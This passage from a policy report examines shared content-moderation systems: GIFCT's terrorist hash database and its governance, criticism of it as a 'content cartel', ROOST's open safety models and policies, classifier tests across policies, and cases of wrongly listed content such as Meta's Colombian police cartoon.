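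The published percentages also don't fit together. The database then held 2.1 million hashes, so if 0.05% were labelled, about 1,050 hashes had a label. The smallest category, misogynist violence, made up 0.04% of the labelled hashes, which would be less than half of one hash. GIFCT may have meant a proportion of 0.05, or 5%, which would be about 105,000 labelled hashes. Either way, the category percentages cover only the small share of hashes that members chose to label and can't establish the make-up of the rest.

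The original rule is better evidence of an imbalance. For its first two years, the database excluded white supremacist attackers' material, however violent, because the UN had not listed them. Part of the imbalance may also reflect how much propaganda Islamic State was producing at the time, and counts of listed hashes cannot separate that from the effect of the rule.

### The dispute over government lists

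In 2021, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights. It found a widespread view among the people GIFCT consulted that the database's narrow scope reflected discrimination in counterterrorism generally, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material. When states draw up a list, it tends to contain the enemies they agree on. If companies then use that list to decide what belongs in the database, it affects what people can post, including on services in countries that had no part in drawing it up.

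Relying on the UN list could leave a violent movement out of the database even if the UN compiled the list fairly. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research arm, compared sanctions lists with ordinary lists of terrorist organisations. Committing terrorist acts may be enough to put a group on an ordinary list, but the UN list includes only groups that have already been sanctioned, and their acts must be serious enough for international sanctions. GIFCT funds GNET, so GNET had no obvious interest in publishing this criticism, and the argument depends only on how the two kinds of list work.

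The argument for a narrow rule is that it limits over-removal. The UN list is public, and companies can't add groups to it. A wider rule gives reviewers at private companies more discretion over what counts as extremism, and many services may act on their decisions. When GIFCT reviewed the rule, it tried to balance human rights activists' fears of over-censorship against the limits of government lists, while keeping the criteria precise enough for companies to apply.

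The review commissioned proposals from outside experts. Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole drew on these in their own chapter and recommended a rule that would ignore ideology, apply worldwide and consider content as well as the group behind it. Another team, including researchers from the University of Queensland and the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, proposed placing material on a scale of extremism instead of sorting it into terrorist and non-terrorist.

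The two sides of this dispute are partly compatible, because a rule can set a high bar for severity and apply it to every ideology. GIFCT's incident procedure comes close, since it requires footage of murder or attempted murder whatever the attacker's motive. The glorification label is further from that standard. Praise for violence varies in degree, and without a list of groups to limit the label's scope, a reviewer also has to decide whose attack counts as terrorism. The risk of over-removal is therefore probably greatest for this label, which covers three quarters of the labelled hashes.

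VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that a working group examined GIFCT's criteria again with START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, and that GIFCT planned to implement the resulting recommendations during 2025.

### How the database makes rules in practice

*Algorithmic governance of 'terrorism' and 'violent extremism' online* (2025) concludes that the shared hash database is changing how law and security work in practice through what it calls "infra-legal" dynamics, roughly meaning rules that emerge from technical systems and daily routines rather than from legislation. It draws on interviews with counterterrorism experts at platforms and a close study of how companies share hashes. The work came out of a research project on security databases that Gavin Sullivan, a human rights lawyer at Edinburgh Law School, led from 2021 to January 2025. In *Law,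 technology and data-driven security* (2022), Sullivan presented the infra-legal idea as a method for studying security systems.

In 2021, GIFCT members couldn't share the hash of a manifesto, partly because the database didn't accept PDFs. This limit had much the same effect as a rule against including manifestos, though no legislature or court had decided that they were less dangerous than videos. A study that looked only at GIFCT's written criteria would have missed this.

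Interviews can show how practitioners understand and use the database, but not how often its rule leads to the removal of lawful posts. The people most familiar with hash sharing also work for the companies that do it.

Sullivan had ties to both the database's critics and its operator. He has represented people on security lists without charge since 2010, including before the UN ombudsperson who handles their complaints, according to Just Security's *Gavin Sullivan*. He had also taken part in GIFCT's working groups since 2020. About a year before the study came out in May 2025, he joined GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee for three years, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Gavin Sullivan appointed to international advisory body* (2024). These positions gave him unusual access to the subject but are also a reason to compare his conclusions with those of researchers who have no role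 at GIFCT.

### From files to links and accounts

A hash identifies a file that doesn't change. A rule is harder to write for the usernames and email addresses that companies share through Lantern, the Tech Coalition's child safety programme. The rule has to describe what a person did, such as approaching children, and the evidence may be a long conversation on another company's service. A company that receives a username without the conversation can't check whether the company that shared it applied the rule correctly. Someone may also have stolen the account, or the username may belong to a different person on the receiving company's service.

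There is still a strong case for sharing such signals. An adult who grooms a child through private messages may never upload a known image, so a hash list would not detect the grooming. A broader signal can reveal the danger earlier, but a mistake affects a person's whole account rather than one file.

In 2022, GIFCT completed the technical work needed to add hashed web addresses from Tech Against Terrorism, a group that alerts platforms to terrorist material. Unlike a file, a web page can change after it is listed, so an address that met the rule at the time may later lead to something harmless. GIFCT planned for a group of members to work in 2026 on audio analysis, protocols for sharing web addresses, and "user journey mapping", which presumably means tracing how people move between services.

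GIFCT has also widened its incident procedure. Since September 2025, it has been able to activate the procedure when an attacker had a significant online presence but produced no footage of the attack. Members then share information about the attacker's online activity. This can help a service find accounts linked to the attack, but it extends the sharing from recordings of murders to a person's online history.

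Civil society groups objected to this kind of growth early on. WITNESS (2020), which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, joined 14 other organisations in criticising the database's growing scope and use when the public had little information about it and people had no remedy for wrongful removals. Just Security's *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of* warned that a voluntary and perhaps temporary arrangement was becoming permanent while governments demanded more removals. The concern is that once companies have built a system for sharing one kind of material, they can easily add another, and each addition can look small beside what the system already does.

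Vague definitions of terrorist content make this worse. Just Security reported that Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then a UN special rapporteur, warned that enlisting companies to police "loosely defined" terrorist content could seriously affect fundamental rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* describes signal sharing as increasingly standard in the industry and links growing government pressure on platforms to risks for free expression, privacy and due process.

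GIFCT's history partly supports these warnings. Its rule has expanded from listed groups to attackers' footage, then to documents and web addresses, and most of the changes followed an attack or a review that exposed a gap. The number of distinct items grew by only about a tenth between 2022 and the end of 2025, so the evidence is stronger for a broadening rule than for rapid growth in entries. It also doesn't show that GIFCT expanded carelessly. Leaving out the Christchurch manifesto would have kept the rule narrow but preserved the bias that critics had identified.

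### Shared policy text

Policy-reading classifiers let organisations share a definition as text, without a list of examples. In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies on risks to teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general safety goal into precise rules. OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, and everyone.ai, which studies how AI affects children.

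OpenAI presents the policies as a starting point and tells developers to adapt them. The policies don't include all of OpenAI's internal rules. The announcement gives no figures for how accurately any model applies them, so a service can tell what the policies are meant to cover but not which posts a classifier will flag.

OpenAI released the policies through the ROOST Model Community, where developers can download packs of policy text, suggest changes and contribute their own policies. People can also translate the text or extend it to other risks. After working with OpenAI, everyone.ai wrote a policy on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much. A list of known files could not cover this risk because it concerns how a chatbot behaves over time.

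Anyone who downloads a teen safety policy like this can edit or delete any part of it, whereas a GIFCT member can ignore a match but can't rewrite the shared inclusion criteria for its own use. As a result, two services may both say they use OpenAI's policy while enforcing different rules. If OpenAI later corrects a badly worded sentence, the edited copies won't include the correction unless each service adopts it.

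The shared definition in Llama Guard 3 is harder to edit. Meta took most of its categories from a list of hazards by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and trained the model to recognise them. Services that use the model therefore start with the same categories and Meta's interpretation of them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports 14 fixed categories in Llama Guard. A service can exempt a category but needs to retrain the model to change how the categories are structured.

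Suppose a forum for young climbers wants to stop dares and dangerous stunts but allow discussion of ordinary climbing. It can add a sentence to the policy on dangerous activities to permit climbing with proper equipment. If the same rule were a fixed category, the forum could turn it off and lose protection against dares, or leave it on and accept that some ordinary climbing posts would be wrongly flagged. Retraining the classifier would solve this, but few small forums have the staff for it.

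### Training on one policy and testing on another

The climbing forum's new sentence helps only if the classifier follows it. The 2026 image-guardrail study tested this by training a model on one policy and scoring it on others. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that accepts images, and wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict. Every test image counted as safe under the first policy, while 59% counted as unsafe under the fifth, which prohibited even kissing.

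The test used 62 pairs of nearly identical images. In each pair, the researchers had edited one image to remove a harmful detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising the type of scene. They trained some versions to imitate labelled answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning, and others with reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the results. Scores are accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others, all out of 100.

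| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

The model in the second row learned to answer "safe" to everything because every correct answer under policy 1 is "safe". As a result, it never caught a breach under the other policies. Any classifier trained on examples with only one answer would probably do the same.

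The other rows show a milder effect. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the model's score on that policy by 14 points and lowered its score on the most permissive one by about 7, while scores on the policies in between changed by less than 4. Fine-tuning on policy 4 made the model worse at the strictest policy and better at the most permissive one. The researchers conclude that current guardrails can't generalise across policies, but apart from the row for policy 1, these results support the more modest claim that training on one policy makes a model less reliable on some others.

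The scores under strict policies also look better than they are. Under policy 5, 59% of images are unsafe, so a model that flagged every image would catch all the breaches, be right 59% of the time, and get an F1 score of about 74. The model without added training scored 70, and the version trained on policy 5 with reinforcement learning scored 73. Only fine-tuning on that policy clearly did better than flagging everything.

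The researchers' own method is meant to produce a model that adapts to any policy. Its best version averaged 49.43 across the five policies, compared with 48.68 for the original model. With only 62 image pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In the first row, which is the most useful warning for a service that edits its rules, the original model flagged more than half of the test images even though the policy it was given allowed all of them. This model had no added safety training, so fine-tuning on a fixed set of categories can't be the only cause. The climbing forum's classifier might likewise keep flagging posts that its new exception allows.

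## Who controls a shared system and who may use it

The climbing forum can rewrite its own policy, but it has no say in how a developer trains the model that applies it. Control over a shared moderation system is usually divided in this way. The four powers are choosing the items on the list or the examples used to train a model, writing the rules, deciding who may use the system, and paying for it. Different organisations can hold these powers, and a company that pays may also have considerable influence over the rules.

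NCMEC is a private organisation whose own analysts decide what joins its list. But in 2016 a US federal court ruled that it is legally a government entity because it performs several essential government functions, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek notes in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). At GIFCT, the companies that use the database also fill it, govern it and fund it.

### GIFCT's founders and its board

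Technology companies at first resisted creating a shared terrorism database. According to Douek, executives worried in 2016 that lawful posts would end up in it, because the definition of terrorist speech is contested. One technology officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking" as soon as they heard about it. In response to attacks in Paris and Brussels, EU legislators threatened new laws if companies didn't adopt voluntary measures. This pressure helped to create the database, though no government ran it. The companies had announced it by the end of 2016.

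Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced GIFCT on 26 June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Who We Are*. On its first anniversary, they promoted it as a way to help smaller companies with fewer resources (Stabile, 2025, *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*). GIFCT's hash database ran on Facebook's ThreatExchange, so one founder also controlled the system that hosted it. In 2019 Facebook announced plans to make GIFCT an independent body, and 2020 was its first year as one. Facebook, now Meta, continued to manage the database until GIFCT took over in 2022.

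Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold seats as founders on GIFCT's Operating Board, even though GIFCT is now independent. The board provides GIFCT's operating budget and makes sure its work fits its mission. GIFCT's members elect up to two more companies to the board for a year at a time, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT (2025) expects the two companies to help the board reflect GIFCT's more varied membership. However, Twitch belongs to Amazon, so an elected seat does not necessarily go to a small company.

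Business for Social Responsibility's human rights assessment recommended a wider board in 2021, more than four years before the 2026 election. GIFCT's rules for 2024 already called for at least one rotating seat for an ordinary member. But GIFCT describes the election as an expansion beyond the founders, so that seat may have been empty.

With both elected seats filled, the founders hold three of the board's five seats. If the board decides by simple majority, they can outvote the elected companies whenever they agree. The chair rotates every year and went to Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

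The board also makes some decisions about content. GIFCT and any member that has signed its information-sharing agreement can add hashes that meet the inclusion rule. But under the incident procedure in force since September 2025, members can share hashes of an attacker's own footage only after the board makes a formal decision, with the executive director involved as needed. The board activated this part of the procedure on 16 December 2025, after an attacker livestreamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. About two weeks later, the database held 6,652 hashes with the Odintsovo label.

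Governments take part in GIFCT as advisers. Its Independent Advisory Committee has 18 experts from civil society and government, and GIFCT has listed an EU internal security official and the UN Security Council's counterterrorism directorate among the committee's members. The Dutch and German governments joined recently. Under the 2024 rules, the committee's chair has a non-voting seat on the board.

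Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network became the committee's chair in 2025, with the Australian government and Gavin Sullivan, the lawyer who studied the database, as vice-chairs. In a letter for GIFCT's 2025 report, Russell called narrowing GIFCT's remit an abrogation of responsibility. He also wrote that the committee unanimously wanted more exchange with the board.

### Who joins, who leaves and who pays

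An applicant to GIFCT has to meet six criteria, which include a public ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity and regular transparency reports. It then goes through a human rights review, after which GIFCT, the existing members and the board confirm it as a member. Companies therefore have a say in admitting their competitors. TikTok was trying to join by November 2019, according to a news report that Douek cites, but became a member only in 2025. The long wait could reflect TikTok's lack of readiness as easily as reluctance among its rivals.

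Business for Social Responsibility used to help with the human rights reviews. GIFCT is bringing that work in-house in 2026, which removes an outside organisation from the admissions process.

Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype also joined in 2025. None of the year's seven new members appears on GIFCT's list of services that have connected or are connecting to the hash database. Anthropic, which develops AI models, may find GIFCT's research and threat briefings more useful than a list of known propaganda videos. Growth in GIFCT's membership is therefore a poor measure of growth in hash matching.

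X, formerly Twitter, left the same year. GIFCT says X wanted to focus on internal trust and safety work. In August 2024, the Sunday Times had reported that GIFCT members thought X's place on the board damaged the group's credibility because of Hamas content on X. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* carried the story and noted that neither X nor GIFCT had immediately responded. The dispute may have contributed to X's departure, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Only members can use the database, so X gave up access by leaving.

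GIFCT made membership dues mandatory in 2025. It received $3,760,921 in contributions that year from members and outside sources, and spent $3,239,223.

| GIFCT's spending in 2025 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Member support | $1,226,367 | 37.9% |
| Administration and operations | $879,937 | 27.2% |
| GNET, its research arm | $391,669 | 12.1% |
| Events and outside engagement | $347,193 | 10.7% |
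| Incident response and the hash database | $215,588 | 6.7% |
| Working groups | $115,642 | 3.6% |
| Fundraising | $62,827 | 1.9% |

GIFCT spent little more than half as much on the database and incident response together as it did on GNET. It can spend so little because members bear most of the cost of using the database, employing the engineers who connect it and the reviewers who check the matches. A company with many reviewers presumably also finds more terrorist material and adds more hashes, which gives it influence over the database beyond its seat and its payments to GIFCT.

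Mandatory dues could gradually reduce GIFCT's dependence on its founders, though they also add a cost for small services. GIFCT reports only its total contributions, so it is unclear how much the founders still provide.

### The argument that cooperation creates a cartel

Douek uses "content cartel" to mean an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove content or people from their services without adequate oversight. She published her argument in February 2020, as GIFCT was becoming independent. Although she does not want companies to stop cooperating, she worries that a group of them could hold as much unaccountable power over speech as a monopoly. The obvious reply is that each GIFCT member decides for itself what to do about a match.

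Douek first argues that cooperation pools power. If one company wrongly classifies an image as terrorist content, the mistake normally affects only its own service. But once the image's hash is in a shared database, other services are much more likely to remove the image too. Douek accepts that GIFCT doesn't require anyone to remove anything, but she argues that most smaller companies lack the time and resources to check individual matches.

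Suppose 20 services find copies of a listed video that only arguably meets the inclusion rule. Eight have reviewers, and four of those eight leave it up. The other 12 have nobody to review it, so they delete every match. The video disappears from 16 of the 20 services, although nobody told any of them to remove it. How closely this resembles practice depends on how often members leave matched items online, which GIFCT's 2025 figures for the database don't cover.

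Companies can also make the same moderation decisions without a shared list. When Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's material from iTunes, other platforms soon followed. Mark Zuckerberg decided to ban Jones from Facebook after hearing what Apple had done. Some of the uniformity Douek fears would exist without GIFCT. But such public controversies are rare, and the database covers hundreds of thousands of items that most people will never hear about.

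Douek also argues that cooperation blurs responsibility. For example, company B might remove a user's video because company A listed it. If members act independently, company B is responsible, and the user can complain to it. That answer is less satisfying if nobody at company B watched the video. Company A judged the video, but the user has no way of knowing that company A was involved.

Her evidence that joint action helps companies avoid scrutiny comes from outside GIFCT. In 2019, Facebook, Twitter and Google removed networks of accounts from China that were trying to discredit protesters in Hong Kong, and all three referred to information they had shared. Only Twitter released its data. It soon emerged that Twitter had also removed innocent accounts, and Twitter, rather than the two less open companies, took most of the criticism. The episode shows why a company might prefer to disclose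 no more than its partners do, though one case can't establish a general pattern.

Finally, cooperation may entrench the largest companies' rules. Douek writes that when major platforms decide that something glorifies terrorism, they also decide for GIFCT's smaller members, many of which must take the system as it is. The founders' majority on the board supports her point. The reply about independence is stronger here than against her other claims, because a small member can still ban far more than the database covers, and it can leave matched content online if it has someone to review it.

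A shared database can even give a small service more choice. JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site run by one Polish man, became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. One option was to remove all Arabic content. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option by helping him find the propaganda, although Douek cites a case study that found joining time-consuming even with help. Joining also made him dependent on the database in a way that X, with its own staff and technology, was not.

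Douek would judge cooperation by the type of content. She accepts it for child abuse images and perhaps for footage of extreme violence, such as the Christchurch video, provided there is proper oversight. Where content is legal, its definition is contested and the question is purely about policy, such as with "glorification of terrorism", she wants each platform to make and defend its own decisions. GIFCT's database falls between these cases because it is both a technical tool and a set of judgements. Her argument is much stronger against sharing hashes labelled as glorification, which make up most of the labelled hashes, than against sharing hashes of attack footage.

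### Pressure from governments

A shared database gives governments one place to apply pressure to many services. The Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and civil society organizations that works on free expression and privacy, hosted a discussion of this in October 2025. Speakers reported growing government interest in hash and signal databases, through both regulation and direct requests for access. They warned that broad or unclear legal definitions could turn a safety tool into a means of censorship or surveillance.

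A mistaken government request can cover a great deal of lawful material. Douek recounts that in April 2019 a French government unit sent the Internet Archive a notice listing more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a page of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of recordings from C-SPAN, the US public affairs broadcaster. That notice went to a single archive, but if a government got similar errors into a shared database, every service that used the database could receive them.

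Law can also make a signal harder to ignore. The Central Bank of Ireland is a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must prioritize its reports of illegal content, such as financial scams. The Global Network Initiative notes that signals from such a body would carry more legal weight than ordinary ones. A company would still decide for itself how to respond to each signal, but it would have less time and a stronger reason to comply.

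Participants suggested safeguards such as preventing bulk downloads, having people review high-risk signals, and publishing the conditions under which an operator accepts or refuses government requests. One participant thought that not using the databases probably carried larger human rights risks, especially for children. Cooperation may also protect small companies from governments. Douek points out that a small platform can cite an established shared process as a reason to refuse when a government privately pressures it to remove a post.

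The Global Network Initiative's summary doesn't identify the speakers or describe particular government demands. It is good evidence of what people who work with these databases worry about, but it can't show how often governments try to influence the databases.

### ROOST's board, funders and model partners

ROOST is a nonprofit that launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with Clint Smith, the chief legal officer of Discord, as chair. Its directors are individuals rather than companies. Its president, Camille François, introduced the first seven in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. They include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla; and Vincent Courson, who works at Google. ROOST has since added three directors, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

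ROOST started with $28 million, according to François's *Launching ROOST*. That is more than seven times what GIFCT received in 2025, though ROOST's figure is not for a single year. ROOST lists nine founding partners: OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Knight Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. Because foundations are among its partners, ROOST depends less on industry than GIFCT does, but some of the same companies are prominent in both. Google owns YouTube, which co-founded GIFCT; Discord has one of GIFCT's elected seats; and Roblox joined GIFCT in 2025.

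Many of ROOST's staff also gained their experience at large platforms. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* records that François was a principal researcher at Google, that chief operating officer Anne Bertucio led Google's open source office, and that head of product Juliet Shen worked on safety at Google and Snapchat and helped to launch Lantern. This experience is useful for building moderation tools. It also means that ideas from a few large companies can reach small services through staff as well as through money, though it doesn't mean that Google directs ROOST.

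ROOST has more control over its software than over the models it promotes. Its review tool, Coop, began as a startup's commercial product called Cove. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). Anyone can now propose a change to the code, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project's daily development, decides whether to accept it.

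ROOST appoints the first maintainers. Its board appoints a technical committee that guides the overall direction and, according to ROOST's *Open by Design*, steps in when contributors can't agree. ROOST keeps ultimate administrative control of the projects it hosts. ROOST's *Project Roles* identifies forking as one check on this control, since anyone can copy the code and develop their own version.

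The ROOST Model Community is a programme that helps services use open safety models and passes their feedback to the developers. OpenAI was its first partner. To qualify, a model must be free to access, run on any platform and be trained specifically for safety work. ROOST also looks for licences that allow commercial use and don't restrict what services do with the model's outputs. In return, ROOST promotes the model, helps with documentation and collects comments from users.

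OpenAI both funds ROOST and supplies a model that ROOST recommends. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised that model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in the launch announcement, based on ROOST's own testing. Roblox, another founding partner, also supplies models. These ties are a reason to want tests by people independent of both ROOST and its suppliers, but they haven't kept other developers out. Zentropi, Mistral and Musubi also supply models, and none of them is a founding partner.

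ROOST has also become more involved in content rules. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported at ROOST's launch that it would make only tools and that platforms would write their own rules. Services still choose their rules, but ROOST's Model Community now distributes ready-made policy text, including OpenAI's policies on risks to teenagers. A service can change its own copy, but it has to persuade whoever maintains the text to change the version ROOST distributes.

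### What an open licence changes

An open licence removes the power to admit users and divides the other three powers differently. The table compares GIFCT's database with gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Power | GIFCT's hash database | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Adding entries or examples | Members and GIFCT add hashes | OpenAI chose the training examples; a service can train its own copy further |
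| Setting rules | GIFCT has one inclusion rule; members decide what to do with matches | Each service writes its own policy |
| Admitting users | GIFCT, its members and its board confirm new members | Anyone can download the model |
| Paying | Members and outside contributors fund GIFCT | OpenAI paid for training; each service pays to run its copy |

Services can use and modify gpt-oss-safeguard without asking OpenAI, and its Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is true of the copies people already have, but OpenAI could remove its own download page. A company can keep using the model after falling out with OpenAI, unlike GIFCT members, who lose access to the database if they leave.

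This answers part of Douek's argument. A service that brings its own policy doesn't have to adopt OpenAI's rules, and no government can add an entry to every copy of the model at once. But Douek also warned that shared classifiers could spread biases in one company's data to moderation on other platforms. Her example was Perspective, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Taringa!, a large Latin American social network, used it. Researchers had already raised concerns that Perspective had an unequal effect on marginalised groups. A policy-reading model reduces this risk only as far as it follows the policy, and tests have found that some models don't follow policies closely.

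OpenAI still has the training data. If the climbing forum's classifier flags ordinary climbing posts despite the forum's exception, the forum can reword its policy or train its copy on corrected examples, but it can't search OpenAI's training examples for the cause. ROOST acknowledges that open-source methods don't transfer neatly from software to AI models, because models need sensitive training data and a lot of computing power. ROOST could rebuild Cove because it had bought the underlying technology. An organisation with only a model's weights could run the model and train it further but couldn't repeat the original training.

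Users of an open model also have no formal say in what its developer does next. GIFCT's members elect up to two companies to its board, while a service that runs gpt-oss-safeguard can only send OpenAI feedback, directly or through ROOST. OpenAI decides whether to fix a reported fault, which languages to improve and when to release another version. It called gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview, and the licence doesn't oblige it to publish updates. If OpenAI stopped work on the model, services could keep running their copies, but they would have to make and pay for their own corrections or wait for another developer to take over.

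## Wrong entries, wrong matches and their correction

A hash list can lead a service to remove a harmless post in three ways. In a false match, the system wrongly matches an unlisted picture to a listed one. In a wrong listing, the system correctly matches copies of an item that doesn't meet the list's inclusion rule. In the third case, the listing and the match are both correct, but the context makes removal wrong, as when a broadcaster shows a propaganda clip to condemn it.

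| Error | Is the upload a copy of a listed item? | Does the item belong on the list? | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | No | Makes no difference | A stricter threshold or a better hash |
| Wrong listing | Yes | No | Deleting the entry and restoring the posts |
| Correct match, wrong removal | Yes | Yes | A decision about the individual post |

Match accuracy measures only whether two files show the same thing. Suppose a service gets 10,000 matches and every one is a true copy of a listed item, so its match accuracy is 100%. If 500 are copies of wrongly listed items and another 1,000 come from news reports that the service allows, deleting every match would remove 1,500 posts by mistake, or 15% of the matches.

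Better matching can make a wrong listing more harmful, because it finds more of the copies. PDQ matched almost every reformatted image in the Australian trial, and it would probably match copies of a wrongly listed cartoon about as reliably.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta made a mistake of this kind with a cartoon about police violence. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the case in detail, based on 24 full and two partial answers from Meta to the Board's questions. The Board hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

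In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment because the cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, one of the internal hash lists Meta uses to find copies of content its reviewers have already judged. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations.

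Only three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it, so without the bank it would probably have stayed online. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters a bank of this type, but that safeguard failed. When the user first appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Other people had posted the same cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still hadn't acted on the alert. It then took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts.

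The 215 appeals are a minimum, since many people never appeal. Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

The bank belonged to Meta alone. CDT (2022), a US digital rights group, told the Board that the bank was probably an in-house database and that it was unclear whether it also contained GIFCT hashes. In a database shared by many companies, the same mistake would be harder to notice, because users would appeal to different companies. If 20 services had split the 215 appeals equally, each would have received about 11, perhaps too few to trigger an alert.

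The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked items with many successful appeals, to limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first request in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023. It described an "appeals circuit breaker", used by some teams, that pauses enforcement on a group of matching posts once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the share of appeals that succeed is high enough. Reviewers can then look at the item again. If they clear it, they can move it to an "ignore" bank so that the system does not flag it again.

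For some established banks, Meta's teams pull out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible review. Meta said time limits would remain specific to each bank and refused to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted. It argued that figures for a single bank could mislead, because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. Later steps can do so, but in this case they restored individual posts without fixing what had caused the removals.

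### The Wikipedia page

In December 2008, the IWF reversed a listing because of its context, without concluding that the content was lawful. The listing was on the IWF's list of web addresses, which British internet providers use to block pages, rather than its hash list. The IWF had listed the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album whose original cover showed a naked girl, after someone reported the page. According to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008), Wikipedia's administrators found the next day that six British providers were filtering access to the site. McIntyre (2008) recorded in *Some thoughts on the IWF / Wikipedia debacle* that the block also prevented many people in the UK from editing Wikipedia.

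After five days of criticism, the IWF took the page off its list. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but in a statement quoted by The Register (2008), it cited the context, the image's age and its wide availability. The IWF also accepted that its attempt to make the image less available had the opposite effect.

Some people thought the mistake was removing the page from the list. Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban on a Wikipedia page* argued that the IWF had given in to pressure. The image's age and availability don't obviously affect whether it was illegal, so the case is better evidence of a dispute about context than of a wrong listing.

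The type of list also affected the harm. Blocking the address cut readers off from the article's text as well as the picture. A hash would have identified only the picture, but it would also have matched copies on every other service using the list. The Register found the cover on Amazon, for example.

### GIFCT's checks on its own entries

The cartoon and the Wikipedia page show how a listing can go wrong, but two cases can't show how often. GIFCT has published some figures on this for terrorist material. Since 2019, a member that finds a match has been able to record whether it agrees that the item belongs in the database. The member that adds a hash automatically supplies the first response by asserting that it meets the rule, so GIFCT counts a hash as having feedback only once it has at least two responses.

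In its 2022 report, GIFCT counted 34,014 hashes, or 1.63% of the database, with feedback from a second member. These hashes represented about 9,000 distinct items. The feedback supported inclusion for 94% of the hashes and indicated that the rest were for items outside the rule. All the feedback on attack footage added under GIFCT's incident procedure was positive.

The 6% that GIFCT calls "false positives" are possible wrong listings rather than false matches, because members were disputing whether the items met GIFCT's rule. Some may not be errors, since a member may have rejected an item that its own rules allow but GIFCT's rule covers. GIFCT says such disagreements often come from differences between companies' policies.

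The two obvious ways to turn this feedback into an error rate both fail. The disputed hashes, about 2,040, make up 0.097% of the database, a figure GIFCT also gives, but treating that as the error rate assumes that every hash nobody else reviewed is correct. Applying the 6% to all 2.1 million hashes would give about 126,000 wrong listings, but GIFCT warns against this because members don't review a representative sample. They tend to comment when they have doubts, which probably raises the share of disagreements. But they can only review items that turn up on their services, and widely shared propaganda may be easier to judge than the rest, which would lower that share.

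In 2022, GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of hashes they had added. The samples covered material from groups on the UN list, attack footage, and hashes that another member had disputed. The companies reported no significant quality errors. They found a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer items that did not meet the rule, which they removed. According to GIFCT, all of those items had some link to terrorist or violent extremist material, and deciding whether they met the rule required expert judgement.

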